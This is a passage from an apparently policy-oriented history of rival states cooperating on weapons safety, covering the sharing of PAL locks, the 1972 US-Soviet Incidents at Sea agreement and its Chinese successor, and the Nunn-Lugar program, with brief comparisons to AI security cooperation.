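The clearest documented step is a speech that John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, gave at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in December 1962, about a week after the United States had submitted its paper on accidental war in Geneva. McNaughton had taught law at Harvard and was a friend of Thomas Schelling, who had argued that each side is safer when its enemy has firm control over its own weapons. The speech was not secret. Senator Humphrey (1962), in *Regional Arms Control Agreements and the Economics of Disarmament*, addressed the same meeting, and an academic journal printed McNaughton's text the following year. McNaughton discussed what the United States was doing on its own to prevent accidental and unauthorized use, but did not explain how to build a lock.

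According to later accounts, American scientists also described the idea to Soviet colleagues at private meetings such as the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from both blocs had discussed nuclear dangers since 1957. This is plausible, since some of the Americans who attended also advised the government. But the accounts are based largely on memory and contain few details of what anyone said.

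The accident measures agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971 did not provide for any transfer of equipment, though the United States is often said to have offered its lock technology that year. Officials who spoke to Sanger and Broad said that the United States had previously shared ideas about such safeguards "but not technologies". Real exchanges on warhead safety came only after the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow declassified some information so that their weapons laboratories could work together.

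Nobody has shown that the American hints changed Soviet practice. The Soviet Union did eventually put blocking devices on its weapons, but its leaders had enough reason to want them without an American speech. They had never trusted their officers much, and in the early years they kept many warheads in separate custody, away from the missiles and aircraft.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) refers to "cooperation with the Soviet Union" on PALs. That description is generous, because McNaughton's speech didn't require even a reply from the Soviet government. The speech is still useful evidence against the claim that security framing rules out cooperation, because two months after the Cuban missile crisis a senior Pentagon official was publicly encouraging the main enemy to make its weapons safer. But it shows only a willingness to share a general idea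 while giving up almost nothing. The later cases are a harder test because rivals wanted more than that.

### Ding's explanation

In "Keep your enemies safer" (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks why a government that would benefit from a safer rival sometimes helps and sometimes refuses. He uses declassified documents and interviews with people who were involved to compare four such cases: American dealings with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, with China in the 1990s, with Pakistan after its nuclear tests of 1998, and with Russia from the mid-1990s.

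Ding thinks a state's decision to help a rival secure its weapons depends on the technology as well as on politics, such as whether leaders fear an accident more than they distrust the rival. The first PALs were simple and somewhat separate from the rest of the weapon. A competent weapons laboratory that learned of a coded switch in the arming system could work out the rest for itself, so the United States could share the useful part in a speech without revealing much about its warheads.

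By the 1990s designers had built the locks into the warhead. Fitting one requires knowing how it interacts with the other components, and much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working with someone who has it rather than from a speech or a manual. Experts from both sides therefore have to meet repeatedly and discuss real designs, and each meeting risks revealing secrets. Ding argues that governments will accept this risk only if their scientists already trust each other and have learned what they can safely discuss. He says American and Russian laboratories had that kind of relationship in the 1990s, but American and Chinese laboratories did not.

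The argument helps explain why the United States volunteered information to the Soviet Union in 1962 but turned down a request from China in the early 1990s. Politics alone can't easily explain this, because the Soviet Union of 1962 was a far more dangerous enemy than the China of the early 1990s. Part of the reason is that the United States gave the Soviets only the general idea, which China could read about as easily as anyone by the 1990s. China wanted the details, and there is no sign that the United States would have given those to Khrushchev.

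There are only four cases, though, and they differed in other ways. Russia in the 1990s was poor and fairly friendly, and Americans feared that someone might steal its weapons. Sharing with Pakistan raised a legal problem that the other cases did not. It is also hard to say whether a transfer took place in the Soviet case, since nobody knows what Soviet engineers did with the information. Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology seems sound, but these cases cannot show how much it matters compared with politics.

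### France, China and Pakistan

American help to France shows what close contact between experts can achieve when politics allows it. From the early 1970s, French scientists described their warhead designs to American scientists, who told them whether they were on the right track. This "negative guidance", which officials sometimes called "20 questions", let the Americans steer the French without handing over designs, which American law restricted. (Sanger and Broad also mention the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an obstacle, but its ban on assistance covers only countries without nuclear weapons, and France already had them.) The talks covered warheads in general as well as safety, and France was an ally, so they are weak evidence of what a government would do for a rival.

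China asked for help with PALs in the early 1990s. Experts in the Clinton administration feared that the technology would improve Chinese warheads and show China how American systems worked, according to Sanger and Broad, and the administration refused. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), a memoir by a former director of Los Alamos, traces contacts between the two countries' nuclear scientists to the political opening of the early 1970s and describes the Chinese as latecomers eager to learn. But those contacts concerned science, nuclear power and civil safety. The two countries' weapons laboratories began working together on arms control and the protection of nuclear material only around the mid-1990s, and they stopped at the end of the decade, when members of Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

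This fits Ding's theory fairly well, but it suggests that trust between scientists is easily lost. In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security center outside Beijing. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, reported that strategic competition had derailed official cooperation there. Experts still met there unofficially in July 2026.

American officials debated giving PALs to Pakistan in 1998, after its first nuclear tests, and again after the September 11 attacks in 2001. Many government nuclear experts favored the transfer because they thought Pakistan's weapons were among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that it would break American law and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Pakistan does not count as a nuclear-weapon state. Some also worried that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons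 from the locks.

The Bush administration instead spent almost $100 million on other kinds of security, supplying helicopters, night-vision goggles, detection equipment and fencing, and training Pakistani staff in the United States. According to the Center for American Progress, rumors spread in 2003 that the package included PALs, which Pakistan denied. In the post *No PALs For Paks*, arms control scholar Lewis (2007) thought Sanger and Broad had established that the United States had not shared them.

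Even when Pakistan received American help, its officers suspected that the Americans really wanted to find the weapons and, if necessary, disable them, so they often would not show where or how they used the equipment. "You are never sure what you really accomplished," a former American official said. Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007) reported that Pakistan's Foreign Office called the newspaper's account distorted and said the country's "red lines" had always been clear.

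The Pakistanis also feared that an American lock might contain a secret switch that would let the United States disable their weapons. A country that builds its own lock from a general idea does not have this worry, and Pakistan is believed to have done so. The United States and the Soviet Union had avoided a similar problem on the hotline by using a commercial cipher machine. Sharing ideas therefore benefits the recipient as well as the giver, though the giver cannot check the result.

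### Objections to sharing

The fear of revealing design secrets has some basis. A modern lock is part of the warhead, and an engineer who understands how it resists tampering may learn how to defeat it or how to build a better warhead. But Agnew, who later directed Los Alamos, thought the government took secrecy too far. He told the Times that anyone who "joins the club" should get the technology, whether India, Pakistan, China or Iran, because preventing unauthorized use mattered most. His view is easiest to defend for basic information. Lewis recalled that in 1999, after a military coup in Pakistan, a friend had proposed declassifying such information. For AI, RAND suggests that discussing risk management and incident reports may be safer than technical cooperation.

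Critics also worry that safer weapons encourage governments to deploy more of them or keep them closer to use. The American record partly supports this. Kennedy withheld weapons from the allies until he had a plan for locks, and the number of American nuclear weapons in Europe kept rising, to about 7,000 in the early 1970s. NATO strategy would probably have required a large number anyway, but the locks removed one of the main objections in Washington to deploying them.

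The concern with China and Pakistan was more about the readiness of their weapons than the number. Both countries long kept most of their warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, which protects against a rogue officer even without coded locks. A government with reliable locks might feel able to give its troops assembled weapons, and would then have less time to correct a mistake in a crisis. Whether the United States should have helped depends partly on what those governments would have done without help. Refusing to help China did not keep its weapons off alert permanently. The Pentagon has reported in recent years that China is preparing part of its missile force to launch on warning of an attack.

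## The Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972

During the Cold War, American and Soviet sailors met almost every day, unlike the two countries' soldiers, who seldom did. By the late 1960s ships from the two navies were colliding, and a nervous gunner could have started a battle that neither government wanted. On May 25, 1972, the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement (INCSEA), which set rules for their warships and military aircraft when they met on or over the high seas.

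There is more evidence of what Soviet officers thought about INCSEA than about the hotline or the test ban, because the Soviet navy helped negotiate it, its commander signed it, and its admirals discussed it with American admirals nearly every year afterward.

### Harassment at sea

Until the early 1960s the Soviet navy mostly stayed near its own coasts. Its commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, then built a fleet for the open ocean, and by the middle of the decade Soviet ships were following the US Navy around the world. The historian David Winkler described their usual tactics in a paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). Soviet ships aimed their weapons at American carrier groups, shot flares, shone searchlights and maneuvered dangerously close while the Americans were launching planes or refueling. A carrier has to hold a steady course into the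 wind to launch its planes, and a ship that is refueling is connected to the tanker by hoses, so neither can easily get out of the way.

The Americans did much the same. Their jets flew low over Soviet ships, and Gorshkov complained that American warplanes trailed Soviet cargo vessels to intimidate them. Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the US Navy from 1970 to 1974, admitted that "it took two to play the game". He had played chicken with a Soviet frigate in the Baltic in 1962, when he commanded a destroyer, and he found such encounters exhilarating as well as dangerous.

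The worst known case began on May 10, 1967, in the Sea of Japan, when a Soviet destroyer collided with the destroyer USS *Walker*, which was sailing with the carrier *Hornet*'s antisubmarine group. Pedrozo, a retired Navy lawyer, writes in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012) that the *Walker* was trying to keep Soviet warships from disrupting the *Hornet*'s flights, though he dates the episode a year too late. The State Department protested to the Soviet embassy. The next day, a second Soviet destroyer hit the *Walker*. The damage was minor, but Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, suggested that the government consider letting the Navy open fire in such cases.

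On May 25, 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes by the carrier *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed into the water, killing its entire crew. A Soviet commander who knew only that the plane had disappeared near an American carrier might well have concluded that the Americans had shot it down.

### From the American offer to the signing

On April 16, 1968 (some summaries say March), the United States had proposed talks on safety at sea. Even after losing the bomber, the Soviet Union did not accept until November 10, 1970, when a Foreign Ministry official told the American embassy in Moscow that the "competent organs" were ready.

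The American diplomat who received this message suspected that recent events had prompted it. The evening before, a Soviet destroyer had collided with the British carrier *Ark Royal* in the Mediterranean, and some Soviet sailors had died. The Soviet Union was also about to release two American generals whose plane had strayed into Soviet Armenia, which had soured relations for weeks. Winkler doubts that any bureaucracy could have reacted to the collision overnight, and he thinks the generals' release just gave Moscow a convenient moment to accept.

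Winkler finds better reasons in what the Soviet navy wanted. At a reception in Leningrad during the first round of talks, an American captain tried to talk with a Soviet ship commander in his early thirties whose hands were shaking. A senior Soviet officer told the American privately that the navy had grown very fast and had given its new missile ships to young men trained on the new weapons. Some of them lacked the maturity or the ship-handling skill, he said, and the navy wanted some controls. The Soviet merchant fleet had also grown more than sixfold since 1945 and was vulnerable to Western navies. And the Soviet navy ranked low among the armed services, so a direct relationship with the US Navy would raise its standing at home. Winkler's evidence comes largely from American participants, some of whom he interviewed two decades later, but the motives are believable and compatible.

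The American security establishment examined the talks at every stage. The National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (February 1971) ordered a study by the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs, with particular attention to military and intelligence factors.

The first round of talks probably began around October 12, 1971, although the Federation of American Scientists gives the date as October 1. Richard Moss, a historian of Nixon's dealings with Moscow, writes in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the talks took place in the week when the two governments announced Nixon's trip to Moscow, which they did on October 12. Winkler writes that the American delegates visited Leningrad on the weekend of October 16 and 17. The second round took place in Washington the following May, days before Nixon left for Moscow. In *Incidents‐At‐Sea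 Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Smith attributes the speed of the negotiation, which took only two nine-day sessions, to the naval staffs who conducted it and to the lack of publicity.

The main dispute was over the Soviet delegation's demand for a fixed minimum distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft. The Americans refused, partly because they needed to get close to collect intelligence. Soviet agents could look at American ships, which regularly opened to visitors in foreign ports, but Soviet ships were much harder to see. The Americans also worried about the law of the sea, which governments were then renegotiating. If a warship could keep others a set distance away on the open ocean, a coastal state might claim a similar right over the waters off its shore.

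The Soviet delegates also wanted rules for encounters between aircraft, which the American delegation had no instructions to discuss, but they agreed to put these off. John Warner, the Navy official who led the American side, reported that the first round had met all the major American objectives. Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, advised Henry Kissinger that a further study should make sure the next round protected American "operational and intelligence interests". A week later, Kissinger (1971) ordered the study in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, asking for an assessment of how new rules would affect American planes flying near Soviet planes and ships.

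In May the Soviet side conceded the issue of distance, on the understanding that it could raise the matter again. The final text included rules for aircraft. Warner, by then Secretary of the Navy, and Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow during the summit.

### What the agreement required

Both navies promised to obey the international rules for preventing collisions, which already applied to ships in general, and added several rules of their own:

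- Ships must stay well clear of each other. A ship that is watching another must not embarrass or endanger it.
- Ships must not hinder the other side's formations, or its ships when they are launching aircraft or taking on supplies.
- Ships must not simulate attacks, launch objects toward passing ships or light up their bridges.
- Pilots must approach ships and aircraft with caution, and must not make mock attacks or perform aerobatics over ships.
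- Ships must signal their maneuvers when they are close to each other, and each side must give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of anything that could endanger ships or planes.

The agreement set no fixed distance, so captains had to judge what "well clear" meant. A mile may be plenty for two ships on parallel courses in good weather but far too little for two turning toward each other in fog. The vagueness made violations harder to prove, but it also meant that captains could not excuse dangerous sailing by saying they had kept a required minimum distance. During the first year, the navies also worked out special signals so that captains without a common language could tell each other what they planned to do.

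The agreement provided for no court or penalties. A navy with a complaint passed it to the other side's naval attaché, and delegations led by admirals met once a year, alternating between Washington and Moscow, to review the incidents. They kept these reviews private, and the Pentagon had a stamp for the papers that read "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY".

The first review opened in Washington on May 14, 1973. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that Vice Admiral John Weinel told his delegation beforehand not to brag or look for secrets, and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right. The Soviet delegates arrived without their luggage, which had missed the connecting flight from New York. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel answered, for reasons he could never explain, that his people had not finished searching it. Alekseyev ordered breakfast,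 and for the rest of the visit he told people that Weinel was an honest man.

The review led to a protocol, signed on May 22, in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships. The promise probably mattered more to the Soviet Union, which had complained about how American planes treated its merchant ships.

### Why the rules left out submarines

INCSEA required surface ships exercising with submerged submarines to show a warning signal, but it had no rules for how submarines should behave toward each other. The United States insisted on leaving such rules out. American submarines followed Soviet missile submarines so they could sink them if war came, and collected intelligence close to Soviet ports. The American submarines were quieter, and Soviet crews often did not know they were being followed. A rule about keeping clear would therefore have restricted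 the Americans much more than the Soviets. It would also have been hard to apply, because a submarine that signals its intentions gives away its position.

Submarine collisions happened both before and after the agreement. In June 1970 the American submarine *Tautog* collided with a Soviet missile submarine it was following in the Pacific. In March 1984 a Soviet submarine and the carrier *Kitty Hawk* collided in the Sea of Japan, and in February 1992, after the Cold War had ended, an American and a Russian submarine collided near Murmansk. The two navies had made rules for encounters in which each could see the other and do about equal harm, but they did nothing about the underwater contest, where the United States was well ahead and did not want to stop.

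### Evidence that it worked

The data on incidents are poor. Pedrozo writes that incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40 two years after the agreement, but he takes the figures from another writer and does not explain what counted as an incident. Bogart's *Book Review* of Winkler's 2017 history says that Winkler lists some 250 hostile encounters from 1945 to 1972, an average of about nine a year, so Winkler must have used a much stricter definition than whoever counted 100. Winkler also lists more than 300 reportable incidents after 1972, but these cover a longer period and include China. Officers had written rules after 1972, which gave them more reason to report a violation.

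John Lehman, Reagan's Secretary of the Navy, is a better source because he had no reason to flatter the Soviet navy. He wanted a much larger fleet and regularly warned Congress about the Soviet threat, yet he said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) quotes him on how this happened. When the Americans noticed a pattern of harassment, they raised it at the next review and it stopped. When the Soviets objected to how American fighters joined up with their bombers, the Americans changed their procedures.

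The first serious test came in October 1973, when the United States and the Soviet Union supported opposite sides in the Arab–Israeli war and sent a combined total of nearly 150 warships into the eastern Mediterranean. Pedrozo reports that no serious incident occurred and gives INCSEA part of the credit. It is hard to say how much the agreement helped, because both governments had strong reasons to be careful regardless.

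The events of 1983 are more convincing evidence. On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet ships then interfered with American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested through the INCSEA channel. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets that if the agreement meant anything they should "cut it out", and they did. At the review the following spring, the Soviet delegation discussed its ships' conduct openly and tried hard to restore confidence. Relations between the two governments were then about as bad as at any time since 1962, so détente can't explain this cooperation, though it may well help explain why the agreement was signed.

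The agreement also survived worse behavior. In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly violating the rules around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. A Pentagon lawyer replied that the review existed to deal with violations, and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans went to Moscow in May but declined the usual outings. Their hosts were somewhat offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

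### The Black Sea, 1988

The most deliberate collisions came near the end of the Cold War, on February 12, 1988, when two Soviet warships rammed the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* off Crimea. The American ships were sailing through waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea. International law lets foreign ships pass through such waters if they do nothing hostile, a right called innocent passage, but the Soviet Union required warships to get permission first. The American ships had come to challenge this rule.

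INCSEA was of little help because the two sides disagreed about whether the American ships had any right to be there, which rules for meetings on the high seas could not settle. After several rounds of talks, the two governments issued a joint statement in September 1989 declaring that all ships, including warships, have a right of innocent passage without notice or permission. The Soviet Union could accept this fairly easily because it had become a major naval power and wanted its own ships to move freely.

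### Why the two navies kept to it

Sean Lynn-Jones, a security scholar, gave an early explanation of why the agreement worked in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985). He emphasized that both navies had an interest in avoiding collisions, and that professional officers dealt with each other directly and out of public view. The rules also needed no inspectors, because captains would notice near-collisions themselves. Either navy could have resumed harassment if the other did.

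Later accounts support much of this, especially on privacy. In another article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler cites an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s. At one, a Soviet admiral admitted that one of his pilots had violated the agreement and said the man would be punished, which the diplomat thought was unheard of in arms control talks. The admiral could hardly have said this in front of reporters. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, also found that the navy-to-navy channel did more to change the two navies' behavior than ordinary diplomacy had.

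Prestige seems to have mattered too. An American captain who attended several reviews said the Americans saw INCSEA as a technical agreement, while the Soviet navy valued it for setting the navy apart from the other Soviet services. If so, the Soviet navy had its own institutional interest in keeping its promises.

### Advantage and restraint

Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is more critical of the agreement. In the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, a summary of a talk on the American records, Zhang argues that both governments cared less about reducing incidents than about doing so in a way that suited their other aims. On this reading, INCSEA did not ease the tension between them but "merely changed the form of confrontation".

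The records show that American officials protected their intelligence gathering throughout the negotiations, rejected fixed separation distances and kept submarines out of the agreement. The Soviet navy probably wanted status and protection for its merchant ships. The agreement still counts against the claim that security framing makes cooperation impossible, because two navies that were preparing to sink each other agreed on safety rules while each sought an advantage, and then mostly followed those rules.

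Zhang's second point is also largely true, but the agreement was meant to change the form of the rivalry. Fewer sailors risked death in games of chicken. The rivalry went on, and in the 1980s American strategy brought the two fleets into closer contact again. Safer encounters may have made that strategy easier to pursue, though nobody has shown that they did.

Like the hotline, INCSEA is not evidence against the confinement claim. The navies gave up harassment, which had some military use because it disrupted exercises and showed displeasure, but they kept all their ships and weapons.

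### The weaker agreement with China

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defense ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Winkler, who advised the American delegation, notes that it borrowed a good deal from INCSEA, including private annual meetings that the two sides take turns hosting. The Americans avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because they did not want to treat China as a Cold War enemy. The agreement also left out INCSEA's special signals, and it was between two ministries, whereas Warner and Gorshkov had signed INCSEA for their governments.

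The agreement between the United States and China did little at first. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement* calls it little more than an agreement "to talk about talking". On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died. The 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island, and China held them for 11 days. In March 2009, five Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship. Two cargo ships tried to snag the sonar cable the *Impeccable* was towing, then stopped in front of the ship and forced it to brake hard.

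The two countries later filled some of the gaps. In 2014 China and 20 other Pacific navies confirmed that they would use a common set of signals, and that November the American and Chinese defense ministers signed rules for encounters between ships, including a ban on simulated attacks much like the one in the 1972 agreement. Rules for aircraft followed in 2015. None of this is binding. The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) points out that the parties have to follow the rules only when practicable and "compatible with mission requirements".

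Several American officers and scholars have called for a full copy of INCSEA with China. Pedrozo, who worked at the Pentagon during the talks that led to the 1998 agreement, opposed the idea. He wrote in 2012 that China's navy was no match for the old Soviet fleet and that the United States should not treat it as an equal and so raise its standing. That reasoning is weaker now that China has more warships than the United States. The standing that INCSEA gave the Soviet navy was also one reason it behaved well, which counts against his argument.

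He had a stronger argument about who does the harassing. From about 2002, most of the trouble came from Chinese fishery patrols, survey agencies and civilian boats, which an agreement between navies would not cover. A wider agreement could include them, as the 1973 protocol extended some protection to nonmilitary ships, but Beijing would have to make them comply. He also thought existing law was good enough. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law* (2016), which he wrote with another naval lawyer, James Kraska, criticized the 2015 rules for adding nothing to military aircraft's existing obligations.

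Pedrozo's strongest objection is that the United States and China disagree about the law of the sea. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted their warships to sail freely, and argued mostly about how ships should behave when they met. China claims a right to restrict foreign military activities within 200 nautical miles of its coast, and wants American surveillance there to end. Pedrozo feared that China would use negotiations to demand fixed distances between ships, as the Soviets had, and would then try to push American ships out altogether. INCSEA did not prevent a similar dispute in the Black Sea, which ended only when the Soviet Union changed its view of the law.

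Winkler is more hopeful, but he sees two further obstacles. The first is that each side now tends to publish video of the other's dangerous flying, and a Chinese admiral is unlikely to admit a pilot's mistake after millions of people have watched it. The second is that Chinese crews may have orders to be aggressive, as the American admiral Samuel Paparo believes, in which case better seamanship would not help much. Winkler would replace the agreement between ministries with one between governments, partly because China's leaders have repeatedly told the defense ministry to break off military contacts, usually over Taiwan. By contrast, the Americans and Soviets held their reviews in 1980 and 1984 despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of a Korean airliner. The United States postponed the 1985 review by six months after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in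 East Germany.

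## Nunn–Lugar and the Soviet arsenal after 1991

In 1991 American officials, who had long worried about what a strong Soviet Union might do with its nuclear weapons, began to worry that a failing one might lose them. Congress responded with a program that paid to secure and dismantle the Soviet arsenal. Its official name is Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), but most people call it Nunn–Lugar, after its Senate sponsors. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who had earlier promoted the risk reduction centers, chaired the Armed Services Committee. Richard Lugar was a Republican from Indiana.

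### The danger after the August coup

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea and cut his communications, including the link he would have used to order a nuclear strike. The coup collapsed within three days. The central government lost much of its authority, and one republic after another declared independence.

The Soviet Union then had somewhere between 25,000 and 30,000 nuclear weapons. According to a CIA list from September 1991, published in *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016), 3,429 long-range warheads were outside Russia. The 43rd Rocket Army, based in Ukraine and Belarus, had more than 1,300 of them, more than the long-range forces of Britain, France and China combined, according to *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014), a Pentagon history of the program. Short-range weapons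 such as nuclear artillery shells and mines were a more urgent worry because they were smaller, more numerous and more widely dispersed.

The Soviet Union had protected its weapons and bomb material mainly by controlling people. Secret police watched the staff, and the nuclear cities were closed to outsiders. Many sites had poor fences and no reliable inventory, which mattered little as long as nobody could travel freely or find a buyer. Once the police state weakened and workers stopped getting paid, these weaknesses became dangerous.

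In December 1991, Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney said on television that if the Soviets had 25,000 nuclear weapons and kept control of 99 percent of them, they would still lose control of 250.

### From foreign aid to self-defense

Nunn and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, first tried to add $1 billion to that year's $291 billion defense bill for humanitarian aid to the Soviet Union and for dismantling its weapons. The United States was in a recession, and a Democrat had just won an upset Senate election in Pennsylvania by stressing needs at home. Conservative Republicans attacked the plan, and Democrats who were accusing President George H. W. Bush of neglecting the country did not want to defend the proposal. Bush would say only that he had "no objection". Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan on November 13, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From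 Pentagon’s Bill*.

Twelve days later the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let Bush spend up to $500 million of the Pentagon's money on destroying Soviet weapons. According to the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), Nunn told his colleagues that this was "not foreign aid, it is self-defense". Lugar said much the same. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who usually voted against foreign aid, wanted his constituents to know that he did not consider this aid. Joseph Biden objected even to the word "assistance", because "we are assisting ourselves".

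*Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a new Harvard study by Kurt Campbell, Ashton Carter and two colleagues, described three ways the Soviet breakup could go wrong. The weapons could be divided among new governments in an unsafe or unstable way; someone could seize, steal, sell or use one; or weapons, parts and knowledge could leak abroad. Carter briefed Nunn and Lugar, who then invited 16 senators to a breakfast on November 21 and found broad agreement. Nunn read out the three dangers in the debate, and the law's findings list them in almost the same words.

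Nunn had also used the security argument for the first plan, but other things changed in those twelve days. The sponsors halved the sum and dropped the retraining of Soviet soldiers. Lugar's support made the plan bipartisan, and the party leaders agreed to stop fighting over it. A delegation from the Soviet nuclear ministry came to Washington to ask for help, and Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican, found its case compelling.

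But the fate of the humanitarian aid suggests that the framing mattered a great deal. Its supporters proposed a separate amendment that provided $200 million to fly food and medicine to Soviet cities. David Boren, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, argued that hunger could bring down a friendly government in a country with 12,000 warheads that could reach the United States. The amendment passed 87 to 7, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid*. Senators who had refused to feed Russians in mid-November agreed to do so at the end of the month, after supporters presented the aid as a way to protect Americans.

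The final *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* authorized up to $400 million to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons, about $1 of every $700 in the defense budget. It put the Pentagon in charge and required the government to count the spending as defense. It also directed the president to encourage repayment in oil or strategic materials. Bush signed it on December 12, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

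In Copenhagen School terms, the referent object was the American nation, and the audience accepted an unusual measure because the nation was under threat. This national securitization produced cooperation after an appeal to generosity had failed to do so.

### How the program worked

The United States provided goods and services rather than money. Each recipient first signed an "umbrella agreement", which exempted American goods from taxes and protected American contractors from lawsuits. Russia signed in June 1992. More detailed agreements followed for each kind of work. The recipient asked for specific help, and the Pentagon hired companies, mostly American ones with local subcontractors, to supply it.

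Some of the aid was heavy equipment, such as cranes and metal cutters, for taking apart missiles, silos, bombers and submarines. The Pentagon also supplied protective blankets, strong containers and safer railway cars for transporting warheads. It later paid for the trains themselves, and for fences, sensors and computerized inventories at storage sites. Russia kept Americans out of the plants where it dismantled the warheads.

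In return the Pentagon had a right to see that the recipient was using the equipment as promised. American teams visited sites to count and examine what they had delivered, and the Pentagon reported to Congress every year. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001) found this oversight adequate, with some procedural weaknesses. (GAO is the office that audits the government for Congress.)

The law also required the president to certify that each recipient was committed to six things, including paying a substantial share of the cost itself, letting Americans verify the destruction, keeping its arms control agreements and not replacing the weapons it destroyed. Biden disliked these conditions because he thought the United States should take any opportunity to destroy Soviet weapons, whatever it thought of Soviet conduct.

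The United States and its partners also funded civilian research by weapons scientists, largely through a center in Moscow, because a designer who had not been paid for months might accept an offer from Iraq or North Korea. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that now runs CTR, counts more than 22,000 former weapons scientists who received civilian work. Many of them did this research part-time and kept their jobs at weapons institutes, so the number who left the field is smaller.

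### Removing the weapons from Ukraine

Ukraine inherited between 1,500 and 1,900 long-range warheads, enough to make it the third-largest nuclear power. It held the warheads, but Moscow kept the means to launch them. In May 1992 Ukraine signed an agreement in Lisbon promising to give them up. Many members of its parliament then had second thoughts, because they feared Russia and thought the warheads were worth a lot of money.

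The American and Russian governments both wanted the nuclear weapons outside Russia removed. In January 1992 President Boris Yeltsin told the American Secretary of State that Russia was considering secretly disabling the missiles there by having its technicians switch a small part during routine maintenance. That November he told Nunn and Lugar that he doubted Ukraine would keep its word, but that he was willing to join the United States in offering it guarantees.

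Ukraine's position was also weaker than it looked. Vitaly Kataev, a Russian missile expert, wrote in 1994 that the warheads had a safe life of about 12 years and that those in Ukraine were at least five to eight years old. Ukraine could not service them properly. He thought that if Russia stopped asking for the warheads, Ukraine would eventually have to pay Russia to take them away.

The three presidents agreed in Moscow in January 1994 that Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia, which would remove the uranium and return some of it as fuel for Ukraine's power stations. According to the Wilson Center's *Nonproliferation*, a summary of a talk by Harahan, Russia supplied fuel rods worth $1 billion and oil and gas credits worth $2.6 billion. In December the United States, Britain and Russia also promised to respect Ukraine's borders.

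Nunn–Lugar paid for much of the physical work. Crews removed the missiles' warheads and sent them to Russia by guarded train. They then drained the fuel, lifted each missile out of its silo to be cut up, blew up the silo and restored the land. The last warheads had left Ukraine by June 1, 1996. Three days later the American, Russian and Ukrainian defense ministers planted sunflowers where a silo had stood near Pervomaysk. Some of the spending was very small, such as the $5,000 a Pentagon official approved that October for lunch, dinner and mementos at the destruction of another missile and its silo.

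American help probably mattered more in Ukraine than anywhere else. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994) judged it crucial to dismantling weapons there and in Kazakhstan. But Ukraine was not a rival of the United States, so its disarmament is weak evidence of what rivals will do for each other. The cooperation between Washington and Moscow over Ukraine is more relevant. They had also shared an interest in restraining China in 1963, but had not acted on it. Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Other governments may well conclude that Ukraine made a mistake in giving up its weapons.

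### From laboratory to laboratory

American and Soviet weapons scientists began working together before the Soviet Union fell. In the summer of 1988, each side brought instruments to the other's test site and measured the size of a nuclear explosion there. The two governments wanted to know whether such measurements could verify compliance with an older treaty limiting underground tests. The Americans in Kazakhstan and the Soviets in Nevada spent weeks living near people whose work they had followed from a distance for decades.

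In February 1992 the heads of the American and Russian weapons laboratories exchanged visits. Siegfried Hecker of Los Alamos traveled to Arzamas-16, the closed city where Soviet physicists had designed their first bomb. He and his hosts agreed to do basic science together, partly to keep Russian scientists employed and partly to get to know each other.

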